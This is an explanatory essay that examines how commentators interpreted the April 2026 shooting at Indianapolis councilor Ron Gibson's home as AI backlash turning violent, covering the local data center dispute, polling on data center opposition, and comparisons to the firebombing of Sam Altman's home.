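# How commentators read the April 2026 shooting at an Indianapolis councilor's home as AI backlash turning violent

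## The shooting, the data center and what investigators have said

In the early hours of 6 April 2026, someone fired about 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a Democrat on the Indianapolis City-County Council. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home, and neither was hurt. A handwritten note at the door read "No Data Centers". Data centers house the computers that run online services and, increasingly, train and run AI models. Gibson had for months supported a plan to build a data center in his district, despite objections from many residents.

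Within days, the newsletter Big Technology, the news outlets Futurism and The Week, and several writers on Substack took the shooting as a sign that opposition to AI was turning violent. They disagreed about whom to blame, but most claimed that opposition to data centers is escalating from petitions, hearings and votes to threats and violence. Testing that claim has to start with the local facts, and some national reports got an important one wrong.

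### The Metrobloks project

The developer is Metrobloks, a Los Angeles startup. Its site covers just under 14 acres near 25th Street and Sherman Drive in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood on the near northeast side of Indianapolis. A drive-in theater operated there until the 1980s, and the land has sat largely unused since. WFIU and WTIU's *Controversial data center is approved for Indianapolis neighborhood* (2026) describes a plan for two large buildings, which company documents call "data halls", with a parking lot, backup generators and cooling systems. The company's lawyer estimated the investment at $500 million.

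Metrobloks presented itself as a small business that builds small data centers in cities, and contrasted its plan with very large "hyperscale" projects. Two weeks before the vote on Metrobloks, the same city commission approved a hyperscale project by Sabey Data Centers that spans roughly 18 football fields, Mirror Indy (2026) reported.

The comparison did not persuade the neighbors. The site is near homes, a public library and one of the area's few grocery stores. Residents feared pollution, noise, heavy use of water and power, higher utility bills, and tax breaks for a development with few long-term jobs. They pointed to decades of contamination in the neighborhood, including lead in the soil. They also objected on planning grounds, because the project did not fit the neighborhood's quality-of-life plan for 2025 to 2030 and Indianapolis had no zoning category for data centers. Josh Riddick,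 an organizer with the Black Church Coalition, argued that if the city allowed a data center next to a grocery store and a library, one could go anywhere. Benson (2026) reports that the building would also stand 70 feet tall, where the zoning standards allowed 38.

AI hardly comes up in these objections. The nearest thing to a complaint about the technology industry came from Gregory Porter, a Democratic state representative, who spoke of "Big tech oligarchs" reshaping local communities. Rauworth (2026), in *Metrobloks data center moves forward in Martindale Brightwood after rezoning approval*, quoted Porter at length, and his specific concerns were again the environment, electric bills and doubts about the jobs. Residents mostly talked about what it would be like to live beside a data center. Later writers who call this a fight about AI are describing what data centers are increasingly used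 for.

Gibson argued for the project in a January letter of "strong support" to the city's planning commission. It was one of two letters in favor, while several dozen people wrote against the project. As Benson summarized it, Gibson expected short-term construction jobs, followed by longer-term work such as landscaping and building maintenance. He thought his constituents were confusing this project with other data centers. This one was smaller, he wrote, would not compete with homes for water, and would have sound barriers. After the commission's vote, he added that the project would bring long-term tax revenue and put a neglected site back to use. He also cited the company's pledge of $2.5 million to the neighborhood and estimates that at least $20 million more could follow. But the company's chief executive, Ernest Popescu, told the commission that the community money could rise to $20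 million depending on the size of Metrobloks's tax abatement, which the parties were still negotiating.

The council was also divided. In February, six of Gibson's fellow councilors had publicly sided with the neighborhood and called on Metrobloks to pause or withdraw until the city had rules for data centers.

### How the approval works, and who voted

Metrobloks needed a rezoning, a change in the legal rules on what may be built on a piece of land. In Indianapolis a rezoning passes through these stages:

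1. A hearing examiner holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation. Examiners are contract employees, and anyone who loses can appeal to the commission, according to Drygas's notes on a 2025 commission meeting. The examiner recommended the Metrobloks rezoning on 12 February 2026, and residents said at once that they would appeal.
2. The Metropolitan Development Commission, which rules on rezoning requests before they reach the elected council, holds its own hearing and votes. It has nine members. The mayor appoints five and the council four, all from the general population, as Documenters' *Marion County Metropolitan Development Commission* (2025) sets out.
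3. The City-County Council gives final approval. It normally passes the commission's rezonings as one package, without separate debate.
4. The councilor for the district concerned can take a rezoning out of that package. This is the call-down: it lets the full council hold a hearing and a separate vote, and the council can then override the commission. Only the district's own councilor has this power, a point on which WFYI's *Martindale-Brightwood data center advances despite months of resident pushback* (2026) had to correct its first version. In 2025 another councilor had taken this route over a data center that Google proposed in Franklin Township.

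The commission took up Metrobloks on 1 April. Gibson had asked for a postponement on 4 March, but this time he spoke in favor, and the crowd booed. He told the commissioners that construction would support roughly 300 jobs over three years. Shortly afterwards, most of the crowd stood to show their opposition. After about two hours, the commission approved the rezoning 6 to 2. Its members asked questions but did not explain their votes.

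Gibson was not one of the six and does not sit on the commission. He does have a vote on the council, but it had not yet considered the project when someone shot at his house. The project was not on the agenda when the council met on the evening of 6 April, and the council did not approve it until 4 May. A citywide moratorium, a temporary legal halt on new data centers, came later in the year.

Many readers will have read that Gibson voted for the rezoning, though he did not. *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (Lee, 2026), in the trade news site Broadband Breakfast, included him among the city leaders who "voted 6-2" for it. After an update in August, the article's summary line still said he had voted. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Indianapolis city councilman says house was shot at* (2026) also describes him as "voting in favor", although the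 opening sentence mentions only "a vote". The headline of the Fox News story *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (Dorgan, 2026) is ambiguous about who voted, but the text correctly says Gibson backed the project. Among the national outlets, Fortune stated explicitly that he was not on the commission.

The correction changes the account of Gibson's part in the dispute but doesn't make that part smaller. He had not voted, but he held a power that no commissioner had, and he said publicly after the commission's decision that he would not use it: "I do not intend to call it down." That left the rezoning in the package and, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting*, nearly guaranteed its passage. Anyone following the case closely would have known that Gibson was the residents' best remaining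 chance of a separate hearing. Nobody has established whether the shooter had followed it that closely.

### What happened on 6 April

Most of what the public knows about the shooting comes from Gibson. In a statement that Monday, he wrote that someone had fired 13 rounds at his front door between 12:45 and 12:50 a.m. and left the note on the doorstep. He said the gunfire woke him and his son, and he ran to reassure the boy. The bullets struck a few steps from the dining table where his son had played with Legos the day before.

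Speaking to reporters that evening, Gibson gave a slightly different account from his written statement. He said he had mistaken the noise for breaking glass and realized it was gunfire only when he saw the bullet holes in the morning. Indy Politics reported that he put the count at 13 to 15 rounds and said his son knew nothing of what had happened. The two accounts are compatible if the written one describes the noise with hindsight. The spoken one explains why police came to the house just after 9 a.m., more than eight hours after the shots. It also means that nobody has publicly described seeing the shooter, so "an individual" in Gibson's statement is an inference, though a natural one.

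Indianapolis Metropolitan Police Department officers found evidence of gunfire at the house. WIBC's *Councilor Ron Gibson's Indy Home Targeted in Shooting* reported several bullet holes in the front door and a shattered glass storm door. In the passages that news outlets quoted, the department did not say how many shots were fired or discuss the note.

Photographs that Gibson provided for WFYI's *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (2026) support both accounts. They show holes in the front door and a sheet of paper with "NO DATA CENTERS" handwritten on it. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* places the paper in a zip-closed bag on the doorstep, while The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member's home* places it under the doormat, though both could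 be true. If CBS News is right, the bag suggests that whoever left the note wanted it to survive the weather and be read, which points to some preparation.

### The investigation

The police department's North District Violent Crimes Task Force took the case, with help from the FBI. An FBI spokesperson told ABC News that the city police were leading the investigation (Sarnoff, 2026, *Shots fired at Indianapolis city councilman's home after vote*). Investigators have said they believed the shooting was an "isolated, targeted incident", and nearly every report repeats that description.

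"Targeted" means that the police thought someone had chosen this house, which rules out stray or random gunfire, but it does not indicate a motive. "Isolated" counts against reading the shooting as part of a wave, but the police used the word on the first day, before they had announced a suspect, and departments often use it to tell neighbors that they are in no further danger. It is weak evidence about whether the shooter had accomplices, and even weaker evidence about whether people elsewhere might do something similar.

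On 7 April The Washington Times (2026) reported that police had made no arrests. The Indianapolis Recorder, a local Black newspaper, reported that police had identified no suspects and were asking the public for tips. Published coverage up to 5 December 2026 contains no later report of an arrest, a named suspect or a confirmed motive. An unreported arrest is possible but would be surprising in a case that made national news.

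That leaves the note as the main evidence of motive. Together with the timing, five days after a heated public vote, it makes a connection to the Metrobloks dispute by far the most likely explanation. News organizations were generally about that confident. CBS News wrote of what "appeared to be a politically motivated shooting", and AP cautioned that the details were not yet clear. But three words are not enough to establish whether the writer was a neighbor worried about lead and electric bills, someone from elsewhere with a grievance against AI or technology companies, or someone with a private quarrel who wanted the police to look at the protesters. They also don't show whether the writer had ever been to a hearing or belonged to any group. Gibson did not claim to know the motive, saying that evening, "I would just ask why."

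Protect Martindale-Brightwood, the best-known opposition group, which residents had formed to fight the project, condemned the shooting the same day and said that "any signage or messaging at the scene" had no connection with the organization. It said that its objections were legitimate, that it would pursue them through dialogue and lawful action, and added that "We will not allow violence to define this movement". The denial does not rule out a sympathizer acting alone, but no published evidence ties the group or any of its members to the attack, and months of letters, hearings and demonstrations are consistent with how it describes itself.

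Metrobloks, Mayor Joe Hogsett and the council's Republicans also condemned the shooting. The council's president, Maggie Lewis, called the gunfire and the note together "an alarming and unacceptable escalation". She was describing a single incident in Indianapolis, but "escalation" soon took on a wider meaning.

### "Turned violent"

News outlets said before the commentators did that a whole movement had crossed a line. By the afternoon of 7 April, the day after the shooting, at least three had said so in nearly the same words.

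Axios made the narrowest claim, which covered only Marion County, where Indianapolis is located. It wrote that opposition to data centers had been widespread across the county, "but this is the first time it has turned violent". Broadband Breakfast wrote in its headline that the "political battle over data centers" had turned violent in Indianapolis. Fortune made the broadest claim. Its article, *A councilmember backed a data center project* (Angelo, 2026), opened with a backlash to AI infrastructure that was growing nationwide and had "just turned violent in Indianapolis". The article then discussed a poll in which 26% of registered voters viewed AI favorably and 46% negatively, bills for moratoriums in several states, the assassination of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk, and the 2024 attempts on Donald Trump's life.

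Within about 40 hours of the shooting, Fortune had linked it to the two larger trends that commentators would connect it to, the public's souring on AI and the rise in American political violence. AP had also raised extremism, citing a George Washington University researcher who said data centers had become a target for several kinds of extremists. Commentators would soon discuss the Indianapolis shooting alongside the attacks on the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, but these first reports did not mention those attacks.

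Writing that opposition, or a backlash, "turned violent" assumes that the movement was responsible for the shooting, when the only known facts were a damaged door, a note and an unidentified person. The wording would fit if the shooter came from the movement, or if others in it later carried out similar attacks. No one could know either on 7 April, and it is still unknown whether the shooter came from the movement.

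## Big Technology: the shooting as a warning about the AI buildout

Alex Kantrowitz writes Big Technology, a newsletter about the technology industry. Four days after the shooting, Kantrowitz (2026) argued in *The AI Data Center Backlash is Now Impossible to Ignore* that AI companies need many more data centers to improve their models, but public support for the buildings is falling as the models get better. He called the shooting a "data point", the most disturbing so far, in a growing unease with AI and its infrastructure. He also cited a Pew survey, bills to halt construction, and a concern that half of the data centers due in 2026 could open late. He concluded that the technology would probably win, but with more difficulty than people had expected.

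### "A crazed opponent of data centers"

The article opens on Gibson's front door and its twelve bullet holes, "all shot by a crazed opponent of data centers". Police had named no suspect, so Kantrowitz was stating as fact what the note only makes likely, and "crazed" has no support at all. A later roundup of commentary, The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?*, attributes the 13 shots only to "somebody". (Twelve holes and 13 shots can both be right if one round missed the door.)

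The word also weakens his argument. If the shooter was deranged, the shooting is evidence about one person more than about the public mood. It fits his trend only if the shooter shared other people's objections and took them much further, which is possible but unknown. But the polls, the bills and the delays would support the same conclusion even if nobody had fired at Gibson's house.

### Is support falling?

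Kantrowitz wrote that only 6% of people polled thought AI infrastructure had a positive effect on the lives of people nearby. The figure comes from a survey of 8,512 US adults on 20–26 January 2026, which Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas*, reported for the Pew Research Center. Pew asked whether data centers were "mostly good or bad" for five things, one of them "People's quality of life nearby". According to the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), only the 6,715 people who had heard at least a little about data centers got this question. Of those, 8% answered "mostly good" and 40% "mostly bad". As shares of all adults, the answers were:

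| Effect on | Mostly good | Mostly bad | Neither | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The environment | 4% | 39% | 14% | 17% |
| Home energy costs | 6% | 38% | 10% | 21% |
| Quality of life nearby | 6% | 30% | 17% | 22% |
| Local jobs | 25% | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| Local tax revenue | 23% | 12% | 12% | 27% |

The remaining quarter had heard nothing about data centers. The 6% is accurate, but nearly two-thirds of adults didn't say whether data centers were good or bad for life nearby. Kantrowitz also left out jobs and tax revenue, where more people saw benefits than harm. Pew asked about data centers rather than "AI infrastructure", and described them as powering "streaming services, artificial intelligence (AI), online banking, and other things".

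A bigger problem is that this was Pew's first survey on the subject, so it can't show that support is "eroding". Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) does show that Kantrowitz was right about the direction. Registered voters' support for building data centers across the country fell from 65% in March 2025 to 45% in December and about 36% on 3–7 April 2026. Support for building them locally halved over the same period, from 51% to about 25%. The firm published the April figures two weeks after the article appeared.

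How many Americans oppose local data centers depends heavily on the question. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a survey of 2–18 March in which 71% opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48% of all respondents who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) puts opposition in February and March at 49%, probably because respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed local construction, while Gallup's results leave almost no room for a middle answer. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) found 49% in favor and 40% against after telling voters what a data center does. In August, ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) gave 46% opposed, and NationofChange's *Three-quarters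 of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reported a far higher figure.

Changes within a single poll series are a better guide than any one of these percentages. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, local opposition rose from 49% to 61% by June and July. In a Politico poll covered in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026), opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 41% in July.

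It is less clear whether this amounts to unease with AI. Local opposition rose 12 points in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, but the share of people who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next decade was 39%, statistically unchanged from the spring. Heavy users of AI were more hopeful about the technology but opposed local data centers about as often as people who never used it. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned the local quality of life. AI came up mostly among the remaining answers. Residents of Martindale-Brightwood had been raising similar concerns about resources and quality of life for months.

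Other evidence suggests that opponents of data centers object to AI itself. Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash* cites a poll by the consulting firm Milltown Partners in which only 8% of opponents said they lived near a data center. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch, a project that monitors local opposition, told Fortune (2026) that people far from any site see data centers as the embodiment of AI: "What they oppose is AI". Some surely do, but the 8% figure doesn't establish that, because people can worry about their water or electric bills before anyone builds nearby. Annenberg's flat trend on AI seems to be stronger evidence about what changed in 2026, though dislike of AI may still be part of the opposition that already existed.

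### What polls can show about violence

These surveys provide very little evidence about the risk of another shooting. Pew Research Center didn't ask about violence in its data center questions. Gallup wrote that strong opposition might lead to grassroots activism, legal challenges and trouble at the polls for politicians who favor data centers.

A survey of a few thousand people is also too small to detect the very few who might commit an attack. If 48% of American adults strongly oppose a local data center, that is well over 100 million people, and at most a handful of them had anything to do with the attack on Gibson's house. Rising opposition might make attacks more likely by enlarging the pool from which attackers come, or by letting one of them feel that the neighbors would approve. It might also make attacks less likely, since people who can win at a hearing or an election have less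 reason to turn to a gun.

Pollsters could better gauge the risk of violence by asking repeatedly whether threats or violence against officials over data centers are ever justified. The answers would still measure only approval of violence, and far more people approve of it than commit it. Existing polls do show that opposition to data centers is widespread, so an official who backs one can expect many angry constituents, almost all of them harmless. The polls give no sign that the shooting discredited the opposition, which kept growing afterwards, but they can't isolate the effect of one attack.

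### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Kantrowitz cited Maine, then close to passing a statewide moratorium, as evidence of political resistance, along with a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he thought unlikely to pass. They had announced the bill on 25 March (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*), twelve days before the shooting.

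He described it as a bill to pause data center expansion, but the text of the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* is much more ambitious. It would stop all building and upgrading of AI data centers. The definition covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts that have either very power-hungry server racks or liquid cooling. The halt has no end date. Congress would have to lift it expressly, after passing laws under which:

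- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centers don't raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, get no subsidies and create union jobs;
- affected communities can approve or reject a project.

The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws. Its findings quote AI executives and scientists on job losses, surveillance and human extinction. The sponsors are using restrictions on construction to pursue broader aims, many of which concern AI itself. The provision on community approval is the closest to the dispute in Indianapolis.

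Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version only on 24 June, with nine cosponsors, including André Carson, the congressman for Indianapolis (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A week later, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that the House Energy and Commerce Committee was not considering a moratorium, though it was about to vote on other data center legislation. LegiScan's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists no action on either version beyond referral to committee.

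In late July, Siegel (2026) reported in *Pallone plots data center crackdown* that the committee's top Democrat, Frank Pallone, was threatening a nationwide moratorium if his party won the House. Democrats won both chambers in November, and on 17 November a group of current and incoming House members urged passage of the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Patteson and Merino (2026) reported the next day in *Daily on Energy* that the committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, remained firmly opposed. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again in January, under a president who wants more data centers and can veto a ban. "Unlikely to pass" was a sound forecast for this Congress and is probably still right for the next, though the idea has much more support than it had in April.

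### "As many as half"

Kantrowitz named no source for the concern that as many as half of the year's data centers could be late. The estimate goes back to a report by Sightline Climate, a company that sells data on energy and infrastructure. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) covered the report in February. Sightline Climate (2026) wrote in its summary that 30–50% of the world's data center capacity planned for 2026 was unlikely to come online before the end of the year. According to Latitude Media (2026), Sightline based this on about 140 large projects totaling at least 16 gigawatts, of which only 5 gigawatts were under construction. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so it was already too late for much of the rest to be finished in 2026.

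Sightline blamed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. A quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get electricity. Sightline analyst Olivia Wang told Latitude Media that community resistance was "now a true material driver of attrition". But Sightline had counted only nine cancellations.

The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. On 1 April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, summarized the article by writing that nearly half of planned US projects were "being delayed or canceled", and pointed to transformers, which can now take up to five years to arrive. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* listed local opposition only among "other challenges". Kantrowitz was more careful. He wrote of delays, said power and equipment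 played a key role in them, and said political opposition "could loom large" as projects grew. He did not mention that the original estimate was global.

Even the careful version may be too high. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) checked sites against satellite images and local filings. They found that two large technology companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Their forecast of how much the biggest companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, which is a reason for some caution, but it plausibly argues that many "late" projects were announcements without financing, equipment or a grid connection, and that no one should have expected them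 in 2026.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that local opposition often defeats speculative rezonings but rarely stops funded projects already underway, though it can delay them badly. They expect a campus for Oracle in New Mexico to be delayed until 2029, after permit and gas pipeline problems that organized opponents made worse. This distinction helps explain Data Center Watch's much larger count, reported by Fortune, of at least 75 projects worth $130 billion that public backlash blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. If most of those projects existed only on paper, blocking or delaying them would hardly affect how much computing power opens this year. It could matter a good deal around 2028, when projects now seeking rezoning might otherwise be ready.

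### The bumpier road

Kantrowitz gave no argument for his view that the technology "will likely win out", and did not explain what winning would mean. His prediction of a bumpier road has held up well. By August, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* ranked public opposition to data centers above energy, chips and China as a danger to the AI boom. Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, who had once welcomed data centers, had just imposed strict new requirements on their developers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center noted that New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers. These setbacks came through elections, executive orders and permit decisions. Axios' account of how the backlash could cripple the industry did not include violence.

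The article treats the shooting mainly as a risk to construction and offers little to the people who might be shot at. A councilor facing a data center vote would not learn from it whether to keep holding hearings in person, what protection to ask for, or how to tell an angry constituent from a dangerous one. Kantrowitz also doesn't consider how fear could affect the vote. An official might drop a project to protect a child at home, or push it through to avoid seeming to give in. Either way, the residents' arguments about lead in the soil and electric bills would count for less.

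## Futurism and The Week: the shooting as one of a series of attacks

Before dawn on 10 April, the day Kantrowitz's article came out, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. By the end of the month, Futurism, a technology news site, and The Week, a magazine that summarizes other outlets' reporting and opinion, had both cited the shooting and the firebombing as signs that anger over AI was turning violent.

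Several attacks with a shared cause would be much better evidence about a movement than one shooting by an unknown person, which is poor evidence on its own. Whether these attacks share a cause depends mostly on what happened in San Francisco, where police made arrests, unlike in Indianapolis.

### The firebombing

The federal case against Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, rests on a sworn statement by an FBI agent, Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*. The agent says Moreno-Gama traveled to California and at about 3:37 a.m. threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5:00 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. He was carrying incendiary devices,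 a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document when police arrested him there. No one was injured in either incident.

The document has three parts. In the first, which is titled "Your Last Warning" and carries his name, Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, which suggests he prepared it without knowing how the attack would end. He added that he must "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill, and he listed names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part is about "our impending extinction", and the third is a letter to Altman in case he survived. Villalobos also alleges that Moreno-Gama emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

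The man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home faces two federal charges and eight state charges, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. The federal charge of attempting to destroy property with explosives carries 5 to 20 years in prison. The other federal charge is possession of an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes incendiary devices, and it carries up to 10 years. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

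Prosecutors have not charged Moreno-Gama with terrorism. U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian promised in a press release from his office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. The release opens by stating as fact that Moreno-Gama threw the firebomb, and says only near the end that a complaint "merely alleges" crimes.

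The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reported that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His lawyers' public statements have focused more on his state of mind and the severity of the charges than on whether he threw the device. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Ward told reporters that Moreno-Gama had a history of autism and mental illness. The San Francisco district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that there was no evidence of mental illness and that Moreno-Gama "understood what he believed his mission to be".

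That answer has looked weaker since a hearing on 8 July. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which a judge pauses a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. The defense was not asking for diversion at that point, but Ward said Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis during the attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Coverage published up to 5 December does not appear to report the outcome of that hearing, or any trial or verdict.

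No court is known to have ruled on who threw the firebomb or why. The evidence that it was Moreno-Gama looks strong, since cameras filmed both scenes and police arrested him at the second. His intent to kill and his sanity are in dispute. If the defense is right about the psychosis, we can learn less from the attack about ordinary opponents of AI, though his fears were still about AI.

### The gunfire two nights later

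The Week also included a second incident at Altman's home, and this one probably doesn't belong in the series at all.

In the early hours of 12 April, San Francisco police went to the Russian Hill neighborhood over "possible shots fired". They traced a car that had driven past a residence, arrested a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man, seized three guns and booked both for negligent discharge of a firearm. The department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) doesn't mention Altman. Police did not book the pair for shooting at an inhabited home, which is a separate offense in California.

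Press accounts of the police report suggest more strongly that the house may have been targeted. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that the car had already driven past the property once when a passenger reached out of the window and apparently fired. A second pass could mean the pair were interested in the house. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) on 13 April that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was the target. The company had good reason to take a threat to its chief executive seriously, so its denial deserves considerable weight.

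It was not widely repeated. ABC News' first report, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (Shapiro, 2026), attributed to police the claim that bullets had hit the residence, but the department's own statement does not contain that claim. Shapiro added that it was unclear whether the pair had meant to target the house. A day after OpenAI's denial, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in the first sentence of Fortune's *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* that the home "was attacked twice in three days", and conceded two paragraphs later that the second incident might not have been aimed at Altman.

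Without the gunfire, the series consists of two attacks, four days and about 2,000 miles apart.

### Extinction and "No Data Centers"

Moreno-Gama, the man charged over the firebombing, allegedly wrote at length about AI killing everyone, while the Indianapolis note was three words long and mentioned only a type of building. The targets were also different. Altman runs one of the companies whose products Moreno-Gama allegedly feared, while Gibson was a local politician who had supported one mid-sized project by a startup. A rezoning decision could have met the note's demand, at least in Martindale-Brightwood, but no city council decision could have met the demands of someone who expected human extinction.

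The attackers also behaved differently. Moreno-Gama allegedly put his name on his document, emailed it to people who knew him and then went to a second building, which was guarded. Whoever shot at Gibson's door left an unsigned note and disappeared.

The motives may still have been related. People who fear extinction from AI often want to stop data center construction, as the findings in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill show, so the same three words could have come from someone with Moreno-Gama's fears.

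There is also no sign that one attack inspired the other. The federal complaint against Moreno-Gama does not mention Indianapolis or data centers, and Matt Cobo, the FBI's acting head in San Francisco, described his attack as "planned". Moreno-Gama could still have read about the Indianapolis shooting before he acted, since it was national news by 7 April.

### Futurism: "A similar story is playing out"

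Futurism's article opens by saying that outrage is "starting to boil over" and that "the pitchforks are coming out", but it describes the two attacks more carefully. It says a man "allegedly" threw the Molotov cocktail, attributes the account of the Indianapolis shooting to Gibson, and does not mention the gunfire of 12 April.

Futurism's next comparison is weak. "A similar story is playing out across swathes of rural America", it wrote, where small towns are continuing a "years-long effort" to keep out data centers that strain water supplies and the power grid. The towns' story resembles the attacks only in that people object to something connected with AI. The towns have campaigned through meetings and votes, and the attacks came late in that campaign. If the effort has gone on for years, it can't be part of something that has only now begun to boil over.

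Futurism then moved to Festus, Missouri, where voters had removed half the city council over a $6 billion data center, and to workers "actively rebelling" because employers made them train their AI replacements. Only a general dislike of AI connects the examples. Describing the voters as leading a "revolt" and the country as being in a "brewing revolt" makes an election and a firebombing sound as if they differ only in degree.

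The rest of the article is about public relations. Futurism contrasted the warnings of Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, with a policy paper in which OpenAI imagined a four-day week and a shift of taxes from labor to capital. It noted that OpenAI had bought TBPN, a technology podcast company, days before The New Yorker published a damaging profile of Altman. After the firebombing of his house, Altman posted a photo of his young son in the hope that it might dissuade the next attacker, and Futurism counted this as "damage control" too. Altman may also have been thinking of his reputation, but a wish to protect his family is a simpler explanation.

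Futurism concluded that the public is refusing to accept "OpenAI's new world order". That conclusion has little to do with the neighborhood dispute over Metrobloks. Futurism doesn't appear to have published a separate article on the shooting, so its coverage of the case seems to consist of one sentence.

Nolan's Fortune article, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (2026), made a more careful case for treating gunfire and lawful opposition as one story. She accepted that the man charged over the firebombing had written about extinction, but argued that a "less extreme, but extremely broad-based" hostility to AI had been growing for years over jobs, the environment, warfare and psychological harm. On this view, the attacks and the town meetings have a common background even if the people involved in one had nothing to do with the other. That is plausible, but it is compatible with almost any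 amount of violence, including none.

The escalation claim depends on people turning to violence after petitions and votes fail them. The timing in Indianapolis fits, since the shots came five days after residents lost at the Metropolitan Development Commission, and after Gibson said he wouldn't ask for a separate council vote. But nobody knows whether the shooter had ever signed a petition. In Festus, opponents won seats in an election, which gives people a reason to keep voting. San Francisco doesn't fit at all, because the complaint describes no local dispute that Moreno-Gama had taken part in and lost.

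It makes sense to report all of this together to show how Americans feel about AI. But Futurism offered only the word "similar" to connect the towns' campaigns to gunfire. Showing that the campaigns lead to gunfire would have required evidence about who the attackers were and what they had tried before.

Other outlets also treated the shooting as one of a series, but with less care. Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) reported on 8 April that police considered the shooting isolated, then placed it in a "slew of attacks" that ranged from graffiti on robots to burned driverless cars. The headline used the plural "proponents" for one councilor. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the attacks on Altman showed "an escalating pattern of violence", and gave as examples the Indianapolis shooting, which came before them, and the Festus election, which was not violent. Even Aleksandar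 Tomic, the Boston College economist quoted there in support of a historical parallel, thought the attacker was "most likely" just a disturbed individual.

### The Week's digest

The Week's *AI: The backlash turns violent* summarizes four writers in three paragraphs: Martin Baccardax of Barron's, Clare Duffy of CNN, Eva Roytburg of Fortune and Brian Merchant, who writes a Substack newsletter. It quotes only scattered phrases, so a reader can't tell whether the sentences in between are the named writer's claims or The Week's summary of the news.

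The paragraph credited to Baccardax lists the firebombing, the gunfire near Altman's house and the Indianapolis shooting, then turns to forecasts of job losses, the concentration of power, and the use of water and electricity. It ends with the question of whether it is any surprise that the backlash has "turned violent", which implies that the violence is a natural result of these grievances. Only water and electricity use featured prominently in Martindale-Brightwood, and nobody can say whether they motivated the shooter. The paragraph also gives 26% as the share of "Americans" who see AI as a positive force, but the poll covered only registered voters. It omits the poll's figure of 46% for negative views, so readers may assume that the other 74% are hostile.

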